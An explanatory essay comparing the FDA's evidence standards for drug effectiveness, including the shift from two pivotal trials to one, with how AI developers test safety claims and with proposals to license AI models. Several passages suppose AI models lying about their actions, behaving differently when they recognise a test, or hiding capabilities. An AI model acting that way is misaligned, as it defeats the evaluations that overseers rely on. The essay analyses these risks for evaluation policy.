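# Independent replication of AI safety evaluations and the drug effectiveness standard

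## What drug law requires and how AI safety claims are tested

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show that it works. Congress has required this since 1962, and for decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, normally expected the proof to come from at least two controlled studies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also make safety claims before releasing their products, for example that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon or that it will not deceive its users. The developers design and run most of the tests behind those claims themselves. The drug rule is an obvious candidate for a standard for such claims, but people tend to misremember who does the drug studies and what question the studies answer, and both details bear directly on whether the rule fits.

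### The 1962 requirement

From 1938 until 1962, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe. According to FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), Congress had grown concerned about misleading and unsupported claims, coupled with high prices, and after two years of hearings it added a requirement of effectiveness. Manufacturers now have to back their claims with "substantial evidence". The statute, in *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the United States Code, defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts trained to evaluate the drug, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims under the label's conditions of use.

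The evidence therefore applies only to a particular claim. A company with good evidence that its drug treats one disease normally needs more evidence before it can advertise the drug for another.

### What makes a study adequate and well-controlled

FDA spelled out the statutory phrase in a regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, which it issued in 1985 and last amended in 2002. A patient who recovers from a cold after taking a pill proves very little, since colds end anyway, and the point of the regulation is to separate what the drug did from what would have happened regardless, from the placebo effect and from biased observation. As printed in FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), it has seven requirements:

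- The protocol (the plan that investigators write beforehand) and the final report both state the study's objectives and its methods of analysis. If the protocol left out the analysis, the report should explain how the investigators chose it.
- The design permits a valid comparison with a control, so that the investigators can put a number on the drug's effect.
- The method of selecting participants gives adequate assurance that they have the disease or, for a preventive drug, that they are susceptible and exposed to it.
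- The method of assigning participants to groups minimises bias and makes the groups comparable in age, sex, severity of disease and other relevant respects. Ordinarily this means randomisation.
- Investigators take adequate steps, such as blinding, against bias on the part of participants, observers and the people who analyse the data.
- The methods of assessing how participants respond are well defined and reliable.
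- The analysis is adequate to assess the drug's effects, and covers how comparable the groups were and what difference any early look at the data made.

The control can take five forms. The comparison group may receive a placebo (an inactive preparation made to resemble the drug), a different dose of the same drug, another drug already known to work, or, where the outcome is objective and the placebo effect negligible, no treatment. The fifth form is a historical control, in which investigators compare their patients with records of similar past patients. FDA usually reserves historical controls for special circumstances, such as studies of cancers with high and predictable mortality, or of general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious.

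Some trials compare a new drug with a known effective one to show that the new drug works as well as the old one. A finding of "no difference" in such a trial can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. FDA therefore expects the company to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference and to explain why the drugs should be considered effective in that trial.

The director of FDA's drug centre may waive any of the seven criteria for a particular study. The regulation also sets two conditions outside those criteria. The drug under test must be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise it is unclear what the results apply to. Uncontrolled studies may support a claim of effectiveness, but they cannot be the sole basis for approving it.

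### Why two trials

The statute's original definition doesn't say how many studies are required. FDA inferred a number from the plural in "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and from a Senate report that treated the phrase as describing the amount of evidence as well as its quality. The agency concluded that Congress generally intended at least two studies, each convincing on its own. FDA made exceptions, Congress added an explicit single-study option to the law in 1997, and in February 2026 FDA officials announced that one trial would be the new default. The reasoning for requiring two studies still matters because people borrow it when they propose a similar standard for AI.

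Much of it is arithmetic. Trials conventionally use a two-sided significance level of 0.05. Half of that, 0.025, is the chance that a useless drug will appear beneficial by luck, which is one trial in forty or 250 in 10,000. FDA pointed out in 1998 that companies run hundreds of such trials a year, so that some false successes were bound to reach the agency. If the drug must succeed in two independent trials, the chance is

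0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, the article that announced the change of default, give the same figures and a neat gloss on them: "one must be lucky twice".

This is the chance that a useless drug passes. The chance that a drug that passed is useless also depends on how many candidates work and how often a trial detects a real effect, as FDA notes in its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. After one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so roughly one in five of the drugs that passed is useless. After a second trial, 81 working drugs and, on average, about half of one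 useless drug remain, so fewer than one in a hundred is useless. The second trial also rejects nine working drugs that passed the first.

The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug and needed any two to succeed, its chance of success would be about 59 in 10,000, nearly ten times as high. FDA said in 1998 that one favourable study among several similar failures is not persuasive unless there is a strong argument for discounting the failures.

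Luck was one of four reasons FDA gave for wanting a second study. A trial may also contain a systematic bias that nobody notices. Its result may depend on the particular hospital or investigator, and so be correct but not general. Rarely, someone commits fraud. A second study helps with all four problems, though not equally. Enrolling new patients deals with luck, but two studies of the same design can share the same flaw. Their errors are then related, and multiplying their error rates greatly understates the chance that both are wrong. For this reason FDA suggested that "replication" may not be the best term. It preferred "independent substantiation", and held that studies of different design, perhaps in other populations or with other endpoints, could be as convincing as an exact repetition, or more so.

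### Who has to be independent of whom

Drug companies pay for the trials and either run them or hire others to do so, so "independent" here does not mean that someone other than the company did the work again. FDA's *New Drug Development and Review Process*, an introduction for small businesses, says that a company that wants to sell a drug must first test it, and that the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research. Prasad and Makary cite estimates that a single pivotal trial costs between 30 million and 150 million dollars. The statutory definition of substantial evidence requires the experts to be qualified but does not specify who may employ them.

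The 1998 wording goes a little further than "a separate experiment". FDA wrote of studies "independent in execution", and its main reason for emphasising independence was the risk that a result depends on one site or one investigator. Using different doctors in different hospitals therefore fits the spirit of the rule. But those doctors can work for the same sponsor, under a protocol the sponsor wrote, and the two studies will still count as two. Approval does not require a new study by people independent of the company.

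The regulator provides outside scrutiny, starting before the large final-stage trials, which usually enrol from several hundred to about 3,000 people. FDA and the company first try to agree on how to conduct these trials. The company's application later includes all the animal and human data, along with its analyses. FDA's physicians, statisticians and other scientists review the application and can redo the company's calculations or try different ones. Inspectors can visit trial sites and compare records with what the company submitted. A company that contests a refusal at a hearing must rely on studies for which FDA has the protocols and raw data. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government may withdraw an approval if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or if the company refuses access to records it is legally required to keep.

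Under drug law, the company that runs the trials has an interest in the result, but the regulator that reviews them has the data, the expertise and the power to refuse approval. This differs from replication by outsiders, but I would not call it a weak form of independence. A rule that outsiders must repeat an AI developer's evaluations would be stricter than drug law about who runs the tests. But if those outsiders could not see the developer's data or delay a release, they would have much less access and authority than a drug regulator.

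### Effectiveness and safety

The two-study expectation applies to effectiveness. The statute sets a separate test for safety, which does not call for two studies. FDA must refuse a drug if the company's reports do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, or if the results show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. The company still bears the burden of proof, but the standard concerns how broadly it has tested the drug's safety.

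Every drug has adverse effects, so FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Substantial evidence of effectiveness is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for approval. A trial big enough to show that a drug works can be too small or too short to show that it is safe, so the company may have to run a larger or longer one.

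The analogy is imperfect because drug law's two-study rule was made for effectiveness claims, and AI developers' claims are mostly about safety. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that FDA evaluates safety and efficacy in parallel, while AI policy has concentrated on harm and paid less attention to whether the systems deliver benefits that would justify that harm. Requiring two confirming studies for an AI safety claim would therefore apply the rule to a different question, which may still be a good idea but needs a justification beyond the drug precedent.

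### Three kinds of AI safety claim

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, an assessment of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Each corresponds to a different claim a developer might want to make.

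A capability claim is that a model cannot do something harmful even if it tries. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not substantially help someone develop a new biological weapon. Developers test such claims by giving the model specialist questions or practical tasks, asking experts to work with it, or comparing people who have the model with people who do not. They often test a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort used to draw out the model's best work. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation was inadequate.

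A developer making a safeguard claim accepts that the model may have a dangerous ability but maintains that something stops users from reaching it. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A developer tests such a claim by sending harmful requests and counting how many succeed, and by paying skilled people to look for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not facilitate harm in 97.98% of single harmful requests made through the company's programming interface.

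The remaining kind of claim is that the model does not tend to misbehave of its own accord, for example that a model working as a software agent will not lie about what it has done. Developers usually test this by placing the model in many simulated situations and having people or other models grade its conduct. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment of this sort had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

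### Claims of benefit and claims of absence

Of the three claims, the safeguard claim looks most like a claim about a drug. A safeguard is an intervention meant to have an effect, and the developer can compare the same model with and without it on the same requests. A fall in harmful answers is a positive finding of the kind the 1962 standard was made for. The similarity does not extend to the stronger claim that there is no practical way around the safeguard, because that is a claim that something is absent.

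Claims about capability and misbehaviour are claims that something is absent, so a weak test has the opposite effect from the one it has in a drug trial. A drug company hopes to find a difference, and a small sample or careless measurement usually makes that harder. A developer testing for a dangerous capability hopes to find nothing, and a weak test makes that easier. The main risk is a false pass, which the 0.025 threshold used in drug trials does not limit. That risk depends on how often the test would detect the danger if it were present. If a test would detect it 80 times in 100, one test misses it 20 times in 100, and two independent tests both miss it 4 times in 100. The second test reduces the risk, but not to anywhere near the 6 in 10,000 for two drug trials at 0.025, and the reduction shrinks towards nothing if the second team uses the same inadequate prompts as the first.

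Rare misbehaviour is even harder to test for. A model that misbehaves in 3 of every 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without an incident, so by the usual 95% convention a clean record of that length cannot rule out that rate. Over a million real tasks, the same rate would mean about 3,000 incidents. This calculation also assumes that the test situations resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which it may not if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about misalignment that the company knows about and misalignment that it does not, and rates severe and pervasive misalignment of the unknown kind "very unlikely". It lists as one limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

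Developers also have little time. Anthropic dated the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September 2026 and announced their successors ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Clinical trials usually take several years. FDA's condition that the tested product be standardised is hard to meet for a product that changes this quickly, and it is natural for a developer to argue from an earlier model instead of starting again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes such an argument: the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

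The drug regulation's point about similarity fully applies here. Two models may get similar scores because both behave well, or because the test cannot detect what is wrong with either. Drug researchers can tell these apart with a study design that FDA described in its 1998 guidance, in which one of three groups takes a drug already known to work. If that group shows no benefit either, the study was incapable of finding one, so its failure is little evidence about the new drug. The AI counterpart is a positive control, in which the developer runs the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability or the flaw and checks whether the test finds it.

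## The move from two drug trials to one

In 1997, Congress allowed FDA to approve a drug on the basis of a single trial. By February 2026, when FDA officials announced that one trial would be the default, most new drugs were already being approved that way. The argument that AI safety claims need two confirming studies because medicines do therefore relies on a rule that FDA had stopped applying to most new drugs. The reasons for the rule may still apply to AI, depending on what goes wrong when companies test their own products and whether a second study would correct it.

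### How single-trial approval became normal

The 1997 amendment added one sentence to the legal definition of substantial evidence. It lets FDA accept a single adequate and well-controlled study plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency judges on scientific grounds that the two together are enough to show that the drug works. Confirmatory evidence can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, trials of similar drugs, laboratory work on how the drug acts, or records of how patients fare without treatment. *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation* (2020), a history of the standard by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, describes the amendment as Congress confirming how FDA already interpreted the statute.

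Companies used the option most in cancer and rare diseases. A rare disease may not have enough patients for a second trial, and once a trial has shown that a drug prevents deaths, it is hard to justify giving another group of patients a placebo. Kristen Hege, a former cancer drug developer at Bristol Myers Squibb, told the trade publication BioSpace that she had debated in the 1990s whether a drug needed one trial or two, and had never since run two for an approval (*FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

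The practice then spread. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, a study of 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017, found that later approvals were based on fewer pivotal trials. Those trials also had less rigorous designs, although they ran longer. The most recent count, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026), covers drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. The share of new drugs approved on three or more trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% were approved on one. AgencyIQ, a regulatory research service, put the single-trial share for 2024 at 66%, according to BioSpace.

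Narayan and colleagues also report that the most common number of studies per approval fell to one starting in 2017. This does not necessarily mean that most drugs were approved on one study. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, found that 19 of that year's 46 new drugs, or 41%, had won approval on one trial.

In the 2026 study, the researchers linked the approved drugs to 6,763 studies in ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register, but most of those studies had nothing to do with approval. For the 2017 drugs, Kaplan and colleagues found an average of about 25 registered studies per drug, of which about six had finished before FDA made its decision.

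Among the linked studies, the share sponsored by companies rose from 44.6% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4% for those approved in 2024, though it fell to 42.2% for 2020. But researchers had up to seven years to register further studies of the 2016 drugs and very little time for the 2024 ones. If universities tend to study a drug after it goes on sale, the company share will look higher for recent drugs even if nothing has changed. Narayan and colleagues list the unequal follow-up as a limitation, though they discuss it as a reason the number of trials may be too low. The sponsorship trend may be real, but these figures are poor evidence that companies sponsor a growing share of the trials FDA relies on. Companies may have sponsored nearly all of those trials throughout the period.

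The yearly averages also need to be read with caution. The researchers give a mean of 3.41 studies per approval in 2016 and 1.39 in 2024, with a jump to 2.49 in 2023 that they attribute to one diabetes drug approved on nine trials. Without that drug, they say, the 2023 mean would be 1.85. To move the average that far, the drug would need about 9% of the weight, but one of the 46 drugs approved in 2017, for example, would have only about 2%. The researchers probably averaged over linked studies, so a drug with many registered studies counted many times. Their percentages seem more reliable, since AgencyIQ's figure for 2024 is close to theirs.

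The percentages are based only on the number of trials, so a trial with 10,000 patients counts the same as one with 100, and the confirmatory evidence does not count at all. Narayan and colleagues say they cannot tell what caused the decline or whether it has put patients at greater risk.

### The case for one trial

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, described the plan to the health news service STAT in December 2025. He made the full argument in the February article he wrote with Vinay Prasad, who ran FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products.

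Prasad and Makary accept that two trials strongly protect against luck when companies test substances that probably do nothing. They argue that companies no longer work like that. Laboratories now work hard to establish how a drug acts before anyone runs a large trial, and researchers can check whether it alters its intended target, whether blood tests and other intermediate measures change as expected, and whether patients then do better. If the results all agree, a second trial adds little, in their view. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and its effect was so large that deaths from the disease visibly fell in national cancer statistics.

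They also argue that counting trials distracts from their quality. If the control group receives poor treatment, the endpoint is dubious or the company chooses its analysis after seeing the data, two or more trials can all give the wrong result. The FDA approved ineffective and unsafe products under the two-trial rule too. They think standards might even rise with a single trial, because reviewers could examine its controls, endpoints and statistics more closely.

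Much of the rest of the case for requiring one trial concerns money and time. Dropping one pivotal trial saves a company tens of millions of dollars or more, and can save years. Prasad and Makary add that cheaper development would weaken the industry's usual justification for high prices, a more cautious claim than saying prices would fall. In response to the objection that FDA already accepted single trials, they say that defaults have a strong psychological influence on people and institutions, and that companies had been unsure when one trial would be enough.

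FDA may still ask for more than one trial if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", if the outcome is short-term, unstable or a surrogate (a stand-in, such as a blood test, for what patients care about), or if the trial has some other weakness.

The argument about design is correct, and FDA had made much the same point in 1998. But it is a reason to improve trials, and FDA could require better controls in two trials as easily as in one. The case for a single trial depends more on the argument from mechanism. Imatinib is a favorable example for that argument because almost any method of testing would have detected an effect that large. A second trial is worth its cost when a drug's mechanism looks convincing but its benefit is modest.

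Makary also told STAT that one well-designed trial can achieve "the same statistical power" as two. This can be true. Suppose a company combines the patients from two planned trials into one, and FDA requires a one-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the drug did nothing) of 0.000625 or less. A useless drug then has the same 6-in-10,000 chance of passing as under the two-trial rule. If each smaller trial had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, both would succeed 81% of the time, while the single large trial would succeed about 91% of the time. The large trial therefore protects better against luck, but only if FDA tightens the threshold. At the usual 0.025, a useless drug is forty times as likely to pass one trial as two, and the February article did not set a stricter threshold.

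### What the critics said

Several former officials objected less to the idea than to how the FDA decided on it and explained it. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been part of the decision and what data had driven it, and said that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for an explanation. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the opinion piece reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. Many of the heart disease trials he had worked on were each large enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials. But he worried that the piece left out too much, including any detail on the monitoring of drugs after sale that was supposed to accompany the change.

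Richard Pazdur, who had led FDA's cancer centre for many years and briefly its drug centre, left the agency in December 2025. According to Al-Faruque, Pazdur told the Wall Street Journal that the one-trial policy and how FDA announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

Other critics thought that FDA was giving away its bargaining position. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, called the plan "self disempowerment", since FDA could already accept one trial wherever two were impractical. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, was less alarmed. He told BioSpace that companies used to have to persuade FDA that one trial was enough, and now FDA has to say why it wants another. He expected FDA to keep asking for two trials for common diseases and doubted that it would approve many more drugs on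 the basis of one. If he is right, the new default will matter mainly when a reviewer doubts a trial and the company does not want to pay for a second.

It is also unclear whether the law allows the plan. The 1997 sentence lets FDA accept one trial if it determines that the evidence is sufficient, which reads more naturally as a judgement about a particular drug than as a general starting point. An FDA official told STAT anonymously that the plan was "not legally sound". Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought the law might be flexible enough to allow it.

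Harpreet Singh, a former division director for cancer drugs at FDA, raised a safety concern that calculating the odds of a chance result does not address. Even one big trial may not show all of a drug's benefits and risks for conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, which affect very large populations. Singh also thought a company would take on more risk by running only one trial, because FDA had recently gone back on agreements with several companies about what evidence it would accept.

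### From an article to draft guidance

At first the policy existed only as a journal article. In *One and Done*, the law firm Gibson Dunn warned drug companies that FDA could change or reverse the policy at any time without a formal process.

In June 2026 FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence, which will replace the 1998 guidance once it is final. The draft lists one trial plus confirmatory evidence first among the ways to meet the standard. In 2019 FDA wrote that two trials "will provide more convincing evidence" than one. It now writes only that several trials can help to provide strong evidence and that companies "may opt" to run more than one, as Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes. Another law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating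 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), says the change may shift the burden to FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

The draft is more careful than the February article about when one trial is enough. FDA generally expects the trial to be "highly persuasive" or the company to have strong confirmatory evidence, usually data from other well-controlled trials of related drugs or diseases. A highly persuasive trial enrols a broad population at several sites, compares the drug with current standard treatment and measures something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness. Its results should also be consistent across secondary endpoints and most groups of patients. FDA warns that the usual 0.025 threshold may not be strict enough where there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, which partly answers the statistical objection. It does not name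 a stricter threshold, and it may accept a looser one for serious diseases without good treatments.

FDA also repeats its 1998 point that trials with different designs can be more persuasive than exact repetitions. Its example is a diabetes drug tested in one trial on patients managing with diet and exercise, and in another on patients already taking two or three other medicines.

Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a guest column of 3 December, still treats the document as a draft. Even the final version will not bind FDA. The column reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if they are exceptionally compelling and their statistical evidence is considerably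 stronger than the usual 0.05 threshold requires.

Both officials who wrote the February article have left their posts. Makary resigned in May 2026, before the draft came out, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton, after support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, 2026, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*). Sara Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, is the new acting commissioner. The policy has outlasted the officials who announced it, which suggests that it has support elsewhere in the agency or the government. Its strongest legal basis is still the 1997 sentence.

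### What goes wrong when companies test their own drugs

Drug companies' habit of publishing their successes and not their failures is well documented. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA's files on 12 approved antidepressants with the results published in journals. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. They had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues judged to convey a positive result, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look about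 a third more effective than FDA's data did.

FDA had seen the failed trials when it approved these drugs, but doctors and patients who depended on journals were misled. A two-trial rule did not help them, because a company can satisfy it without publishing its failed trials. US law now requires companies to post trial results on the public register, generally within a year, with fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day. According to Narayan and colleagues, FDA had issued four notices of noncompliance by 2021 and collected no fines. For the randomised trials in their study, the average delay rose from 841 days in 2016 to 1,226 in 2020.

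Even among published studies, those sponsored by companies report favourable results more often. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-sponsored ones reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Carelessness does not explain the gap, because company studies did about as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies prefer to run trials that they expect to succeed. But a company also decides what to compare its drug with, at what dose and by which measure, and the standard checks for bias mostly don't cover those decisions.

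Prasad and Makary concede that FDA has let manufacturers test new drugs against control drugs that Americans no longer use, a practice for which critics have faulted the agency. A company can randomise and blind such a trial properly, report it honestly, and correctly conclude that the new drug is better than the old one. But a doctor still would not know whether the new drug is better than what patients are taking now, and repeating the trial would only produce the same result.

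Narayan and colleagues suggest that FDA could require independent replication of company-sponsored studies, or data from trials the company didn't fund. Neither FDA's old default of two trials nor its new default of one includes such a requirement.

One trial is sometimes not enough, and a second can overturn its result even if the same company runs it. AMX0035 was a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease in which patients progressively lose the ability to move. In a trial with 137 participants, those who took the drug declined slightly more slowly over 24 weeks than those on placebo. The two-sided p-value was 0.03, about 24 times as large as one trial would need to match the two-trial rule. FDA approved the drug in September 2022, largely on that trial. The manufacturer, Amylyx, then completed a trial with 664 participants that lasted twice as long and found no benefit, and in April 2024 it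 announced that it was taking the drug off the market. FDA may still have been right to approve the drug for dying patients with few other options, and its 2026 draft leaves room for such decisions.

### Which remedy would help with AI

Prasad and Makary's main reason for dropping the second trial is that biologists can now explain why a drug works. AI developers cannot yet explain in comparable detail why a model refuses a request or behaves honestly in a test, so they have much less mechanistic evidence to replace a second study. AI evaluations also closely resemble the exceptions in the February article, for which FDA might still ask for two trials. A score on a set of test questions is a surrogate for what people could do with the model, and a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt.

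The use of related evidence applies better to AI. When Anthropic cited Fable 5's low risk as evidence that Opus 5's was low, it did roughly what a drug company does when it cites trials of a similar drug. FDA's conditions for using such evidence are a reasonable guide. FDA asks how similar the mechanisms are, whether researchers measured similar outcomes, and how consistent the effects have been across the drug class. It also wants a well-controlled trial of the new drug itself.

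A second study is the right remedy for only some of the failures in drug testing. AMX0035 had too little data, and the remedy for that is more data, whoever collects it. For an automated AI test, more data is easy to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in no more than 1 run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour, and it can do these itself. Tests with human participants are more like clinical trials. They are slow and expensive, and usually small enough that a second test would add a lot of evidence.

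Detecting selective reporting requires access to all of a developer's test results. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time. A developer that runs five independent versions of the test on a dangerous model has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could then publish alone. If the clean result was luck, an outsider who repeats the published version will probably catch the problem. If the developer chose that version because it was weak, the outsider will get a clean result too. Either way, nobody will learn about the four unpublished tests unless the developer has to register its tests before running them and give all the results to someone who can check them against the register. Turner and colleagues could expose the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had the complete files. Someone who reads only a developer's system card, like a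 doctor who reads only the journals, can't see which results were left out. The record on late trial results suggests that a duty to disclose achieves little if nobody enforces it.

Repeating an evaluation helps least when the comparison was badly chosen. An AI developer can compare a new model with an earlier one that was already risky, or measure its abilities with weaker prompts than someone trying to misuse it would use. Repeating the evaluation exactly will reproduce the flattering result, just as another trial against an outdated drug would. The remedy is to have someone without a stake in the result choose the comparison, or at least approve it before testing begins, and to include a positive control. FDA reviews trial plans in advance, but outdated controls still got through, so the reviewer also has to be willing to send a plan back.

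## Proposals to approve AI models the way drugs are approved

FDA can send a weak trial plan back because the company cannot sell its drug without FDA's permission. AI developers in the United States need no such permission to release a model. Since 2023, researchers, executives and officials have proposed requiring it, usually under the slogan "an FDA for AI". Most of the argument has been about the licence. The proposals go into much less detail about what evidence a developer would need to get one, and whether anyone else would have to repeat the tests to check it.

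### The licence and the experiments

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, calls the agency's work "approval regulation". In his draft essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he defines this as a regulator requiring a firm to experiment with a product before selling it, then using the data to decide whether the firm may sell all or part of it. Many governments require a fee, a form or a test before someone can open a business, and many inspectors visit factories, but few of these regulators decide product by product based on experiments they have required.

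A drug company runs more experiments than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than the company's own managers. It also has good reason not to mislead the regulator, because it earns most from its newest products and so will need approval again. According to the AI Now Institute, one of the FDA's main achievements is that companies learned how their drugs worked because they had to produce evidence to sell them.

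The regulator loses much of this influence once it has approved a drug. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. A later study found that more than 70% of such commitments for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016 were late by the end of 2020. AI developers would probably be no more reliable if they promised to arrange an independent repeat of their safety tests after release. The repeat has to happen before approval if it is to affect the decision.

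### What evidence the proposals ask for

Two of the most detailed proposals start from the regulation of medical devices and aircraft rather than drugs, so neither inherits the two-trial rule. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, is based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. Its model is FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical devices. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and asks which of FDA's methods would work at which stage of building and selling an AI system.

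Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer must get the regulator's authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The developer submits details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of the model's abilities, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. The experiments take place after training, followed by verification and then a check against the list. This joint planning resembles the FDA's practice before large trials.

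The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal gives outsiders a larger role. The developer still has to prove its case, but the regulator evaluates the critical evidence directly, and third parties audit the model before approval. The institute also wants evaluators to have structured access to models and their components, and suggests testing models under real conditions in a controlled setting. In 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quoted by the AI Now Institute, OpenAI head Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency, specific tests that a model must pass, and audits by experts from neither the company nor the agency.

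The proposals are much less clear about what counts as passing. Altman spoke of stated percentages on stated questions but didn't name any. *Certified Safe* would pass a model that meets every requirement on a list, but it identifies writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments for each item as two of five major challenges. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that defining the approval gate will require significant work. These gaps are not damning this early, since FDA's current regulation on adequate and well-controlled studies came 23 years after the law. But none of the proposals yet contains an AI equivalent of the 0.025 threshold.

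The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could set a pass mark for a general-purpose model, because testers would have to list every possible harm in advance. It thinks the FDA's approach carries over best to a finished product with a particular use, where a regulator can compare benefits with harms. It also notes that machine-learning researchers have widely failed to reproduce published findings, which could make it very hard to show that some products work. This is a good reason to want replication, although the institute is discussing evidence of benefits, not safety.

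Carpenter's definition requires experiments but does not set a number. The executive summary of *Certified Safe* calls for verification, and that of *Safe before sale* calls for third-party audits. Either could include rerunning the developer's tests, but neither term requires it. This matters because an auditor who only reads the developer's records can catch a misreported score but will usually miss a weak test. The Ada Lovelace Institute maintains that third-party evaluations have proved better than a company's own across industries, but this does not settle which kind of third-party work an AI regulator should require.

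*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a short article by Hatheway (2026), makes the plainest call for replication. It proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and funding separate from commercial pressure. The institutes would test models before and after release, publish their methods and results, and "replicate company safety claims". Hatheway does not say that a release should wait for their results.

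### Whether AI is enough like a drug

Carpenter argues that approval works for medicines because a regulator can identify the product, the company responsible for it and the things likely to go wrong, and can see when the company runs an experiment and what it finds. He doubts that the most capable AI models meet these conditions, though he says he has not shown approval to be impossible. Although his doubts are about licensing, several also count against a rule that someone must repeat a developer's tests.

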